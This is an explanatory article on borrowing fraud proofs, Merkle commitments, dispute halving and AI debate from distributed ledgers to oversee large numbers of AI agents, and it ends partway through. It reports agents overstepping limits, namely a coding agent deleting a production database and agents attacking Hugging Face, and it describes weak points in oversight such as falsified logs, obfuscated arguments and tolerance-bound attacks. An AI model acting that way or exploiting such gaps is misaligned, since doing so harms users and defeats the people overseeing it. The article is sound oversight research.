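# Fraud Proofs and Availability Sampling for Overseeing Many AI Agents

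## The problem of reviewing many agents, and what ledgers offer

Fraud proofs and availability sampling let a participant with little computing power rely on a large batch of work it cannot recheck. A fraud proof is a short piece of evidence, quick to check, that a particular step in the batch broke the rules. Availability sampling means requesting random pieces of the data behind a batch to test whether all of it is available for others to check. Both come from distributed ledgers, the shared record-keeping systems behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ethereum. In 2026 several research groups built related systems for AI agents, programs in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools that can run commands, edit files, send messages or make payments.

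An organisation can run thousands of such agents at once. Each agent leaves a trail of action records, and each record contains the instruction behind one action, the context, the tool call and the result. The overseer, which is the person, company or trusted monitoring system responsible for what the agents do, has time to look closely at very few of these records.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, solved a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids some 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Reading the messages at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, close to four years of full-time work, not counting everything the agents wrote but didn't send.

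Reading selectively after an incident is also expensive. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside investigators worked through about 1,300 transcripts, each the log of a single agent's run. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for experiments and for analysing more than 70,000 messages. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable.

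Even with a language model as the reviewer, judging an action takes far more text than the action contains. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) had a model judge every action in a set of recorded workplace tasks. An average run took 8.15 audits and 47,800 tokens, or nearly 5,900 tokens an action, though an action might be a one-line command. To tell a routine deletion from a harmful one, the auditor has to read the agent's task and its earlier actions. When the model audited only the actions flagged by a set of lightweight rules, token use fell to 14,600 a run, but the share of harmful runs detected also fell, from 81.5% to 72.8%.

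Reviewing only a small share of agents' records is risky because a single mistake can do serious harm. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) gives examples, including a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of records has a 1% chance of finding a single such action, and would find it only after the database had been deleted.

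### Full nodes and light clients

A distributed ledger is a list of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, with no central owner holding the authoritative one. In a blockchain, the best-known kind, participants called block producers gather new transactions into blocks. Each block contains its transactions and a short header, which includes a hash of the previous block. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that a standard function computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. Anyone who altered an old transaction would therefore have to alter every later header too. A consensus procedure settles which chain the network follows when there are rivals. Fixed validity rules, such as a ban on spending coins one does not have, determine which transactions the network allows.

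A full node on the network downloads every transaction and checks it against the rules. A light client, such as a phone wallet, downloads only the block headers and assumes the transactions behind them are valid. Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin (2018) point out in *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* that this works well until most of the block producers are dishonest. A dishonest majority could publish a block that creates money out of nothing, and light clients would accept it even though full nodes would reject it at once. Bigger blocks make this problem worse because fewer people can afford to run a full node, so more people rely on headers alone.

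Al-Bassam and colleagues proposed that full nodes send light clients fraud proofs of invalid blocks. A light client then needs a connection to only one honest full node willing to send these proofs, for a protection that used to require an honest majority. The majority still matters for other things, such as stopping producers from undoing valid payments. The overseer of a large group of agents is in much the same position as a light client, because it can't recheck the work itself and needs someone who can.

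### Fixing a batch with one hash

On its own, a light client can verify only that a given transaction belongs to a given block. It does this with a Merkle tree, which works just as well on action records. Suppose a batch has eight records, R1 to R8. Whoever assembles the batch hashes each record to get h1 to h8, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash, the root, is left.

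```
                      root
             /                    \
         h1234                   h5678 *
        /      \                /      \
    h12 *      h34           h56       h78
    /  \      /   \         /   \     /   \
  h1    h2  h3    h4 *    h5    h6  h7    h8
```

The root is a commitment to the batch: a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, that fixes the data so that anyone can detect a later change. Suppose the overseer holds only the root, and the agents' operator produces R3 and says that it was in the batch. To prove it, the operator adds the three hashes with a star, h4, h12 and h5678. The overseer then does four small calculations:

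1. Hash R3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 together with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 together with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 together with h5678, and compare the result with the root.

If the two agree, R3 was the third record in the batch and matches what the operator presented, character for character. The overseer can check this without the other seven records. Each doubling of the batch adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one of the 2.7 million messages in the Navier–Stokes run would need 22 hashes, about 700 bytes.

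Such a proof shows only that a record is in the log, and the record may be false. Nobody can tell from the root alone whether R3 describes a permitted action, whether anyone still has a copy of R1, or whether the agent did something that was never logged.

The technique does not require a blockchain either. *Right to History* (2026) applies Merkle trees to a log of agent actions on one personal computer, with no network of nodes that must agree. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) keeps a local chain of hashes and periodically commits to it on a public ledger. A public ledger is worth the extra cost when the parties belong to different organisations and neither trusts the other to keep the fingerprints safe. Inside one company, the overseer can store the fingerprints somewhere the agents cannot write to.

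### Three ways to trust a batch

After a commitment fixes the contents of a batch, the overseer still has to decide whether to accept it. The most direct way is to recheck everything, as a full node does. This requires trusting no one, but every checker has to do the work of checking the whole batch.

Another approach is to accept the batch unless someone disputes it. *Game of Coding* (2026) describes this method, usually called optimistic verification. Someone does the work elsewhere and submits the result, often with a bond, which is money they lose if a dispute shows that they cheated. The result stays provisional for a fixed period, called the challenge window, during which challengers may inspect it. If one of them objects, the two sides repeatedly halve the range of steps in dispute until one step remains, and a referee with little capacity checks only that step. If nobody objects,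 the result becomes final without any work by the referee. The Arbitrum and Optimism networks already run this way, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Both are rollups, systems that execute transactions away from the main ledger and post the results to it.

The remaining option is to require a proof of correctness in advance. Some rollups attach to each batch a mathematical proof that every step followed the rules, and the ledger accepts no batch without one. Ruan and Zhang (2026) describe the tradeoff in *AGNT2*, a design for a ledger on which agents hire and pay each other. A batch becomes final as soon as the ledger has checked its proof, without waiting for challenges, but someone has to pay to generate the proof, and the method restricts which computations the system can run.

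For agents, the approach worth borrowing is to accept a batch unless someone disputes it. The overseer lacks the resources to recheck everything. An advance proof needs a statement that can be expressed mathematically, such as "this program, given this input, returns this output", and "the user would have wanted this folder deleted" can't be. A proof can still cover rules that a program can test, and Hua and colleagues suggest using such a proof in place of their trusted verifier. In a dispute, though, the referee can be a person or a trusted model that reads the one contested record in context and decides.

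A referee who reads only disputed records can have far less to review. At the 5,900 tokens per action that Zhang and colleagues measured, reviewing a batch of 10,000 records takes 59 million tokens, while reviewing five disputed records takes about 30,000. The other records go unchecked unless challengers read them, so the method depends on what can be called the honest-challenger assumption: at least one capable, honest challenger checks the work and can raise a dispute in time. That challenger also needs the data. If a producer publishes a root but withholds the records behind it, challengers have nothing to dispute. Availability sampling is meant to address this problem.

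### Where the roles match

The table pairs the main roles on a ledger with their nearest counterparts among agents.

| Ledger role | Counterpart for agents | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Block producer: gathers transactions into a block and publishes the header | The agents' operator, or its logging software, which gathers action records into a batch and commits to it | Loose. The agent misbehaves and the operator keeps the record, so fault and record-keeping may lie with different parties |
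| Transaction | Action record | Loose. Fixed rules decide whether a transaction is valid, and the network can discard a bad one. An agent's action has usually taken effect already |
| Full node | Challenger | Loose. Full nodes that apply the rules correctly reach the same verdict. Two competent reviewers may differ |
| Light client | Overseer | Close. Both hold commitments and cannot recheck the batch, though the overseer can also stop the agents |
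| Referee: often a smart contract, a program that the ledger's own nodes run | A trusted person or program that decides one disputed record | Close where a program can test the rule, loose where the decision takes judgement |

Most of the looseness arises because language models' output varies from run to run on identical input. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) contrasts this with Ethereum, where a transaction gives the same result wherever and whenever a node executes it. A full node can therefore check a transaction by running it again, but a challenger who reruns an agent may see it do something else, which does not by itself make the first action wrong. Ruan and Zhang accept this limit in their own design. When a service relies on a language model with randomness in its output, their fraud proofs can expose a breach of the payment or ordering rules, but they do not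 determine whether the model's answer was good.

### What researchers have tested so far

Outside ordinary transactions, researchers have mostly tried the parts one at a time. Several systems apply them to inference, the computation by which a model turns an input into an output. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* covers three of these systems, Verde, OPML and TAO. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes a procedure that narrows a dispute to one layer of the model and then to one matrix multiplication. *EigenAI* (2026) combines a challenge window with light audits, in which a few randomly chosen nodes rerun a request. These methods help a customer check that the advertised model produced the answer. They are little help against the agent that deleted the database, because a model can compute a disastrous command without making an arithmetic error.

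Work on payments and damages deals more directly with what agents do. Ruan and Zhang's system has a design target of 300,000 to 500,000 transactions a second, but nobody has deployed it. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype built on a public test network. An operator posts a bond before its agent acts, and outside watchers may dispute a claim for damage afterwards. The scheme excludes data leaks and irreversible transfers, because nobody can put a credible limit on the harm beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues also compared it with plain escrow, where a central platform holds the money, and the two paid out identically on covered losses. The ledger changed only whom the parties had to trust, which supports the view that an overseer inside one organisation can do without it.

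In studies of audit sampling, risk tends to determine what gets reviewed. *BRA-Audit* (2026) divides a fixed number of audits among cooperating agents, placing them where the most unaudited work has built up. The lightweight rules of Zhang and colleagues serve a similar purpose.

A search of research preprints up to early December 2026 found no study that tests fraud proofs, challenge windows, availability sampling and random audits together on agents' general conduct. The search did not cover forums or company sites.

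Hua and colleagues come nearest. In their scheme, the company that provides an agent registers promises that a program can test, such as "email only the addresses on this list", and deposits money to back them. After every tool call, software signs a hash of the session's records and sends it to the user. A user who spots a breach files a challenge and posts a bond. The provider then has three days to give the records to a trusted verifier, who rules against the provider if the records are missing or do not match the hashes. Hua and colleagues ran 16 challenges this way on a live network. Separately, they tested the promise checks on recorded sessions from three agent benchmarks and caught 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained a violation. The figure rose to 79.8% when the software logged users' approvals and similar facts in a structured form.

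Those averages make the method look somewhat better than it is. AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide hostile instructions in an agent's input, accounts for 427 of the 709 runs, and the checks caught 93% there. On the other 282, nearly all of them customer-service tasks with policies about confirmation and eligibility, they caught 18%, or 59% after the change in logging. Everyday office work probably resembles the second group more than the first. The percentages also measure what a program can find in a faithful record, not how many users would have noticed the breach and filed a challenge in time. The scheme has no random audits or availability sampling, and it excludes every promise that takes judgement to apply.

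## Fraud proofs for work that can be rerun

Fraud proofs work best on a computation that someone else can repeat and get the same result. A challenger makes a fraud proof after rerunning a batch and finding a step with a wrong result. The proof contains the disputed step from the batch, the data it read, and the hashes that tie both to a commitment the checker already holds. The checker, which may be a light client or a referee, reruns only that step and compares the result with the one in the batch. It doesn't have to trust the challenger, because the two results will match if the accusation is false.

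Checking takes little computation because one wrong step is enough to reject a batch of any length. Only someone who wants to confirm the whole batch personally has to rerun every step.

### Inside a ledger's fraud proof

The 2018 design by Al-Bassam and colleagues applies this to a block of payments. Full nodes keep the ledger's state, which is the list of all account balances, in a Merkle tree. The block header contains the root of that tree after the last transaction and a root for the block's own data. With only these two commitments, a challenger who found the final balances wrong would have to send the whole block to show it, since the error could be anywhere. The design therefore makes the block producer write extra state roots into the block at regular intervals, for instance after every ten transactions. These intermediate state roots divide the block into short periods, each with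 a claimed state before and after.

A light client stores no balances, so the fraud proof must include a state witness. The witness lists each balance that the period's transactions read or change, with a Merkle proof that the balance belonged to the earlier state. The client uses the hashes in those Merkle proofs to confirm the old balances, then updates the balances and uses the same hashes to compute the new root.

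Suppose Ana has 10 coins and Ben has 3, and a transaction moves 4 coins from Ana to Ben. A dishonest producer publishes the root of a state in which Ana still has 10 and Ben has 7, which creates 4 coins. The fraud proof contains the transaction and the two old balances with their Merkle proofs. The client works out that the new balances should be 6 and 7, computes the resulting root, and finds that it differs from the published one.

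The client's full verification function has four steps:

1. Confirm that the accused block is one whose header the client has stored.
2. Use the Merkle proofs to check that the supplied pieces of data sit at the stated positions in that block.
3. Read the pieces as a starting root, a list of transactions and an ending root, and confirm that they make up one complete period.
4. Apply the transactions in order, using the state witnesses, and compare the result with the ending root.

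If the first three checks succeed and the roots in the fourth differ, the client rejects the block permanently. Without the third check, a challenger could leave out a transaction and make a correct ending root look wrong.

Al-Bassam and colleagues give example proof sizes for 225-byte transactions grouped into periods of ten. For a block of 0.25 MB, which holds about 1,100 such transactions, the proof takes 14,090 bytes. For a 1 MB block it takes 14,410. Quadrupling the block size adds only 320 bytes because the period still has ten transactions and only the Merkle proofs get longer. On a laptop, their prototype verified a proof in 1.5 milliseconds for either block. Generating one took 290 milliseconds for the smaller block and 982 for the larger, including the time to check the entire block. For the larger block, the client therefore did about 1/650 of the challenger's work. The extra roots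 add 32 bytes for every 2,250 bytes of transactions, or 1.4%.

An overseer could use the same structure to enforce a rule that depends on a running total. Suppose a team of agents may spend a combined $500 a day. The state is the amount spent so far, and the logging software commits to it after every ten action records. A challenger who finds a wrong total, or one above the limit, sends the ten records and the total committed just before them, and the referee adds up ten payments instead of a day's worth.

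### Settling a dispute by halving

A ledger can publish a root after every ten transactions, but a long computation has too many steps for this to be practical. For 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, a 32-byte root after each step would fill 35 terabytes. Instead, whoever ran the computation can reveal intermediate states only after someone disputes the result, and then only a few of them.

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed a method for this that they later called refereed delegation. A client with little computing power gives the same program and input to several servers and learns the correct answer as long as one of them is honest. If all the answers match, the client accepts, since the honest server gave that answer too. If two differ, the client acts as referee while the servers search for the step where they diverge.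 In the fuller version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's length, and a prototype called Quin applied the method to Windows programs on live cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the older idea of rival provers in front of a weak verifier to Feige and co-authors, and lists debate between AI systems as a related field.

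In refereed delegation, several servers do the full work every time. Optimistic verification drops the guaranteed second run and relies on a challenger to do it voluntarily, which is where the honest-challenger assumption comes in. Once a challenger has objected, the dispute runs in much the same way. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML* (optimistic machine learning), describe the exchange between a challenger and the submitter, the party that did the work and posted the result. The two agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. The challenger gives a hash of the state at the midpoint. If the submitter agrees with it, the dispute moves to the second half of the computation, and otherwise to the first half. They repeat this on the remaining half until one step is left. In a computation of 16 steps where the submitter went wrong at step 11, the dispute takes four rounds:

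| Round | Steps in dispute | Midpoint | Submitter's reply | Steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | After step 8 | Agrees | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | After step 12 | Disagrees | 9–12 |
| 3 | 9–12 | After step 10 | Agrees | 11–12 |
| 4 | 11–12 | After step 11 | Disagrees | 11 |

The referee takes the state after step 10, which both sides accept, runs step 11 and sees whose result matches.

A dishonest submitter can't avoid being caught by giving false answers during the dispute. If it accepts the challenger's correct midpoint, it still has to defend its false final state in the second half, and if it rejects the midpoint, it has to defend a false midpoint in the first half. Either way, the remaining range starts with a correct state and ends with one the submitter has misstated, so the last remaining step must contain an error. A party that stops answering loses when its time runs out.

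With 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion, the first ten halvings narrow the dispute to about a billion steps. Ten more leave about a million, another ten leave 1,024, and the last ten leave a single step for the referee to rerun. The challenger sends one midpoint hash per round, for a total of 1,280 bytes over the 40 rounds. The last step also needs a proof of any memory it reads. Conway and colleagues use a 27-level Merkle tree to cover 4 GB of memory, so each such proof adds 27 hashes.

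The dispute takes fewer rounds if the challenger gives more checkpoints in each. With 15 checkpoints, each round divides the range by 16, so 2⁴⁰ steps take ten rounds but require 150 hashes instead of 40.

### From payments to language models

Running a language model is also a long series of small steps, so the same procedure can settle whether a model produced a given output. The referee in opML is a smart contract that can execute one instruction of a simple simulated processor. That processor can't use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. It also has at most 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which takes up about 26 GB.

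Conway and colleagues therefore divide the dispute into two phases. The parties first repeatedly halve a graph whose nodes are large operations, such as matrix multiplications, which they compute on ordinary GPUs. Once they find the disputed node, they translate only that node into simple instructions and repeat the halving on those. With 2¹⁰ nodes of 2³⁰ instructions each, the dispute still takes 40 rounds, but only one node in 1,024 has to run on the slow processor. The simulated machine loads data as needed, so the whole model never has to fit in its memory.

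*Verde* (2025) narrows disputes over training in a similar way, first to one training step and then to the first operation where the two sides diverge. The referee checks only that operation, which can take two orders of magnitude less computation and communication than rerunning the whole step. To rerun the step, the referee would need a copy of the model's state, which can be many gigabytes.

### When honest machines disagree

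Halving works only if two honest parties get identical results, and with language models they often don't. One cause is random decoding. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. This is easy to fix by recording the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates random numbers by a fixed procedure. A rerun with the same seed makes the same choices.

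Rounding causes more trouble. Floating-point numbers, which computers use for most calculations of this kind, have a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format has no room for the 1. Subtracting before adding gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary with the hardware, the software and the way the server groups requests. The results usually differ only slightly, but changing one bit of the data changes the whole hash. As *Game of Coding* points out, a dispute procedure that compares hashes then treats rounding differences in honest work as cheating. A tiny difference can also change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks, after which the texts diverge.

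Some designs remove the differences. Conway and colleagues use fixed-point numbers, which slightly reduce the model's accuracy, and software that does floating-point arithmetic identically on every machine. *EigenAI* keeps the GPU's own arithmetic but fixes everything that could affect it: the type of GPU, the driver, the software package, the order of additions and the seed. A rerun then gives the same output byte for byte, so one honest checker with the same type of GPU can detect a false result. To penalise the operator, a committee must rerun the request inside trusted hardware and vote, and the design assumes that honest checkers hold at least two-thirds of the money staked by all checkers.

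Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, instead let honest results differ and set a limit on the difference for each operation. One kind of limit comes from the mathematics of rounding. When a computer adds n numbers one after another, the error is at most γ times the sum of their absolute values, where

γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is the largest relative error in a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the 32-bit format. For 4,096 numbers γ is roughly 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Rounding errors partly cancel, so Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic limit that holds with at least 99.93% confidence, and this gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The other kind of limit comes from measurement. They ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, recorded how far the results of each operation differed between machines, and multiplied the largest differences by three. For language models these measured limits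 were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

In a dispute, the parties use the measured limits to narrow their disagreement to one operation. On four models this took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once. Dividing the disputed range into 12 or more parts each round cut the number of rounds on one model from about 11 to about 3. The remaining operation is then checked against the theoretical limit. If the result falls within that limit, a committee votes using the measured limit.

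Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system by nudging a model's intermediate values, within the permitted limits, to try to change its answer. Under the measured limits, no attack succeeded, and honest runs on 1,000 inputs triggered no disputes. Under the probabilistic limits, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Under the worst-case limits, up to 58.6% succeeded on BERT-large, an older and smaller model. Limits loose enough never to accuse an honest party therefore leave room for a cheat to change the answer undetected. Tight limits depend on good measurements and an honest majority on the committee.

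The results are encouraging but cover a narrow case. Each attack tried to change only one label or one predicted token, while an agent may write thousands of tokens in a row, any of which might be a near tie. Finding no false disputes in 1,000 runs is also statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30 in a batch of 10,000.

### Rerunning a sample or relying on hardware

A checker can also rerun a random share of the work instead of using the dispute procedure. In *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025), the party doing the work enters its intermediate results in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, with a small rate of false matches. The checker recomputes a random sample of the intermediate results and looks them up in the filter. If it samples 10% and the other party skipped 50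 of the results, the chance of missing all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, ignoring false matches.

A party that does all the work correctly but reports a different final answer would pass this check, since every sampled result is genuine. The checker has to redo entire tasks, chosen at random, to catch it. If it redoes 10% of tasks, it misses nine out of ten isolated false answers. Dallachiesa and colleagues call this rate the "confidence level", which makes the guarantee sound stronger than it is.

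Trusted hardware gives a faster answer. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program, its inputs and its outputs. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* describes a hybrid that checks this signature and provisionally accepts the result in under a second. Attackers have bypassed such hardware's protections before, so the result stays open to challenge, and the operator must sometimes supply a mathematical proof for a randomly chosen output.

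For these random checks, the algorithm selects about 1% of batches and then one output from each, so a single false output in a batch of 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected. Nearly all the protection comes from the hardware and from challengers who rerun the model. The design's speed and cost figures come from simulations.

### Replaying an agent that reads a changing website

An agent's output depends on what it reads as well as on its instructions. Suppose an agent has to book a flight for less than $400. It opens an airline's page, sees a price of $380 and books. An hour later a challenger reruns the agent, which now sees a price of $450 and books nothing. Neither run contains an error. The page is part of the input and its price had changed, so the challenger ran a different computation.

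A meaningful replay gives the model the page as it was at 10:00. When the model calls the booking tool, the replay returns the recorded result, since a real call would buy a second ticket. The operator therefore has to record a good deal at the time:

| What to record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The instructions and all earlier context, exactly as the model received them | A small change in wording can change the output |
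| Every page, file and message the agent read, with the time | The originals may change or disappear |
| Hashes of the model's weights and software, and the type of GPU | Another version may round differently or be a different model |
| The decoding settings and the seed | They determine which tokens the software picks |
| How the server grouped requests | Grouping can change the order of additions |
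| Every tool call and its result, in order | The replay can then continue without acting on the outside world |

The designs for verifying models already provide for some outside data. A request in *EigenAI* can include a Merkle root that commits to the documents and tool results the prompt refers to, and the simulated machine in opML reads outside data from a store of named items.

Even a full record supports a replay only as long as the agent behaves as it did the first time. If the replayed model requests a different airline's page, the log won't contain it. This matters little in a dispute over an exact replay, because the first difference is already evidence that the recorded output was wrong, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the agent would have done under other rules.

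Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied that question for organisations that want to change an agent's safeguards. They tested two filters that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. They couldn't tell from a log of 7,200 runs whether either filter was acceptable, because the log contained no refusals and so didn't show what the agent does after one. They then saved copies of the agent's working environment and reran only the runs that each filter would have blocked. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with half the agent calls. An overseer who expects to ask such questions needs to save copies of the environment as well as logs.

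A complete record can still be false. If the operator's software stored an invented page with a price of $380, rerunning the model on that page would still match the record. An ordinary encrypted connection lets the agent's computer verify that a page came from the airline, but gives it no proof to show a third party. To address this, the overseer can route the agents' web traffic through a separate machine that the agents cannot alter and that hashes each page as it arrives.

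The challenger also has to be able to run the model. Yao and colleagues designed their system for models with public weights. A company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have the weights, so only the provider, or an approved checker it gives access to, can repeat the computation. *Refereed Learning* studies how a weak checker could test a model it can only query, and finds that the known methods of refereed delegation don't seem to apply directly.

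### A correct output can be an unacceptable action

On a ledger, rerunning a transaction also shows whether the rules allowed it, because the function that computes the new balances returns an error if the payer has too little money. A challenger who reruns a language model gets no comparable check. The model turns a prompt into text, and any correctly computed text counts as valid.

If an exact replay of the Replit agent's run produced the same deletion command, the operator would win the dispute, because the stated model did produce the stated output. The replay would rule out explanations such as a cheaper model secretly doing the work or someone editing the output afterwards. It would not show whether the agent had permission to delete the database or should have asked first.

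## Fraud proofs when misconduct is a matter of judgement

Where a rerun can't settle whether an agent was allowed to act, a challenger could still try to prove misconduct from the record. For that to work as reliably as it does with payments on a ledger, three things have to be true:

1. Someone wrote down a rule before the action, and the rule sorts every step into allowed or forbidden.
2. The action record settles every fact that the rule mentions.
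3. Whenever a run as a whole breaks the rule, at least one small step breaks it too, and the referee can apply the rule to that step alone.

If all three conditions hold, an honest challenger who has found a violation always wins and a false accusation always fails. Ledgers meet these conditions by design. The code that executes transactions is the rule, Merkle proofs establish the balances, and a wrong final balance implies a wrong step somewhere.

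With agents, any of the three conditions can fail. Without a written rule, the verdict depends on who the referee is. Without a complete record, the referee can't tell what happened. If no small step shows the breach, the referee has to read as much as the challenger did, so the fraud proof no longer saves the referee any work.

### A payment, an email and a code change

Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $500 on one order and places an order for $620. All three conditions hold because the rule compares two numbers, the record contains both, and the referee needs nothing else. But even in this simple case, an incomplete record could lead the referee to convict an agent that did nothing wrong, for example if it left out a chat message from the day before in which the user wrote "go up to $700 for this one".

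Suppose a support agent writes to a courier: "Please deliver after 4 p.m., because Ms Okafor has chemotherapy in the mornings." The record holds the exact text and the recipient, so nobody disputes the facts. The company forbids agents to disclose private information without need. The courier needed the time but not the reason, so most reviewers would probably call this a breach. They might well disagree about "she walks slowly, so please wait at the door". The disputed step still consists of only one email and the customer's instructions, but neither side can predict the ruling, and an honest operator can lose.

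The company could tighten the rule, for instance by forbidding any outside message that names a medical condition or treatment. A program could catch some violations, but it would miss a message such as "she is at the oncology ward until noon". Publishing past rulings as examples would reduce the disagreement but not end it.

The hardest case is harm that arises only from a combination of actions. Suppose a coding agent makes three changes in a week. On Monday it has the login service write full requests to a log file, to trace a bug. On Wednesday it moves all log files to shared storage so that engineers can search them. On Friday it gives an outside contractor's tool access to that storage, because the contractor needs performance charts kept there. Each change has a sensible reason and would probably pass review, but together they expose customers' passwords to the contractor, because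 the logged login requests contain them.

Repeated halving would stop at Friday's change, because the system was safe on Monday morning and unsafe on Friday night. But a referee who reads only that change sees a routine grant of access. To see the harm, the referee has to know what the storage contains and how it got there, which may mean reading thousands of lines of code. On a ledger, a Merkle proof supplies the relevant part of the state in a short message. Code has no equivalent unless someone wrote a suitable test beforehand, such as one that logs in with a dummy password and then searches for it in everything the contractor can read. With that test in place, the leak would be as easy to prove as the $620 order.

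Without the test, a challenger who understands the leak could still explain it in three steps: passwords enter the log, the log goes to the storage, and the contractor can read the storage. If the operator denies only one step, the referee only has to check that one.

### Debate between two models

AI debate develops this idea and is the closest counterpart to bisection for questions of judgement. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models on tasks too complex for people to judge directly. Two models argue for opposing answers and narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller questions until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The person's decision determines which model gets the reward.

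*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change that one model writes and another reviews. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The model that wrote the code defends the function by tracing its execution on that input. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can then settle the dispute by checking the version number, without reading the code.

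In theory, debate lets a judge with modest computing power decide any question in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This requires both debaters to play perfectly, for which they need unlimited computing power. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), experiments found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but so far the gain has not carried over to settings with little or no such gap. Disputes over agents resemble the first setting, since the challenger has read records that the referee hasn't.

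*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power. Its example is a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and experts can't read every draft. One model writes out a complete argument for its draft, the other disputes a step, and a person judges that step. The honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

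The verifier may need many human judgements. Because these judgements vary, in one version of the protocol the first model states, at each step, the probability that a judge would say yes. If its opponent disputes a figure, the verifier collects many independent judgements and compares the share of yes answers with that figure. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates this protocol with its constants. The verifier draws 192 × d² × log 100 samples, where d is 150 times a measure of how strongly the final answer depends on the individual probabilities. If that measure is 1, the formula gives about 29 million samples. Constants in such proofs tend to be loose, and a model that imitates human judges could supply the samples, but no overseer could run the protocol as it stands with human judges.

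A more basic obstacle is that someone must write out the whole argument. For the code change, the author would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written so that people can judge it may have far too many steps for a model to produce, even when the model's own working is short.

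### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

If the debaters don't write everything out, they have to choose which part of an argument to expand, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions, and found that the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

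For example, suppose two debaters are given a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know that it has factors, but finding them would take an impractical amount of computation. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that no range contains one. The honest debater knows that one of the ten claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. It has to guess, and then its opponent divides the chosen range again. An argument with ten subclaims a round and six rounds has a million endpoints, so if only one is false, a random path reaches it in one in a million debates on average.

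The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same. Any step the judge checks will be right in an honest argument and almost always right in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments for their physics questions already had around 30 claims with less than half of each argument laid out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a single claim to rule for the honest side.

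This problem doesn't arise when a challenger can rerun the work, because the rerun shows which half contains the error. A challenger that judges conduct may not know which half to dispute. Suppose it has seen many similar codebases and strongly suspects that the week's changes leak passwords, but hasn't found the code path that leaks them. The operator's model can claim, separately for each of a thousand functions, that the function never passes a password on. The challenger may lose even if it is right about the leak, because it doesn't know which claim is false.

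A debater can also exploit vague words, for example by using "private" in one sense early in a dispute about the courier email and in another sense later. Barnes and Christiano address this with cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't fit its answer to the current argument.

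### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

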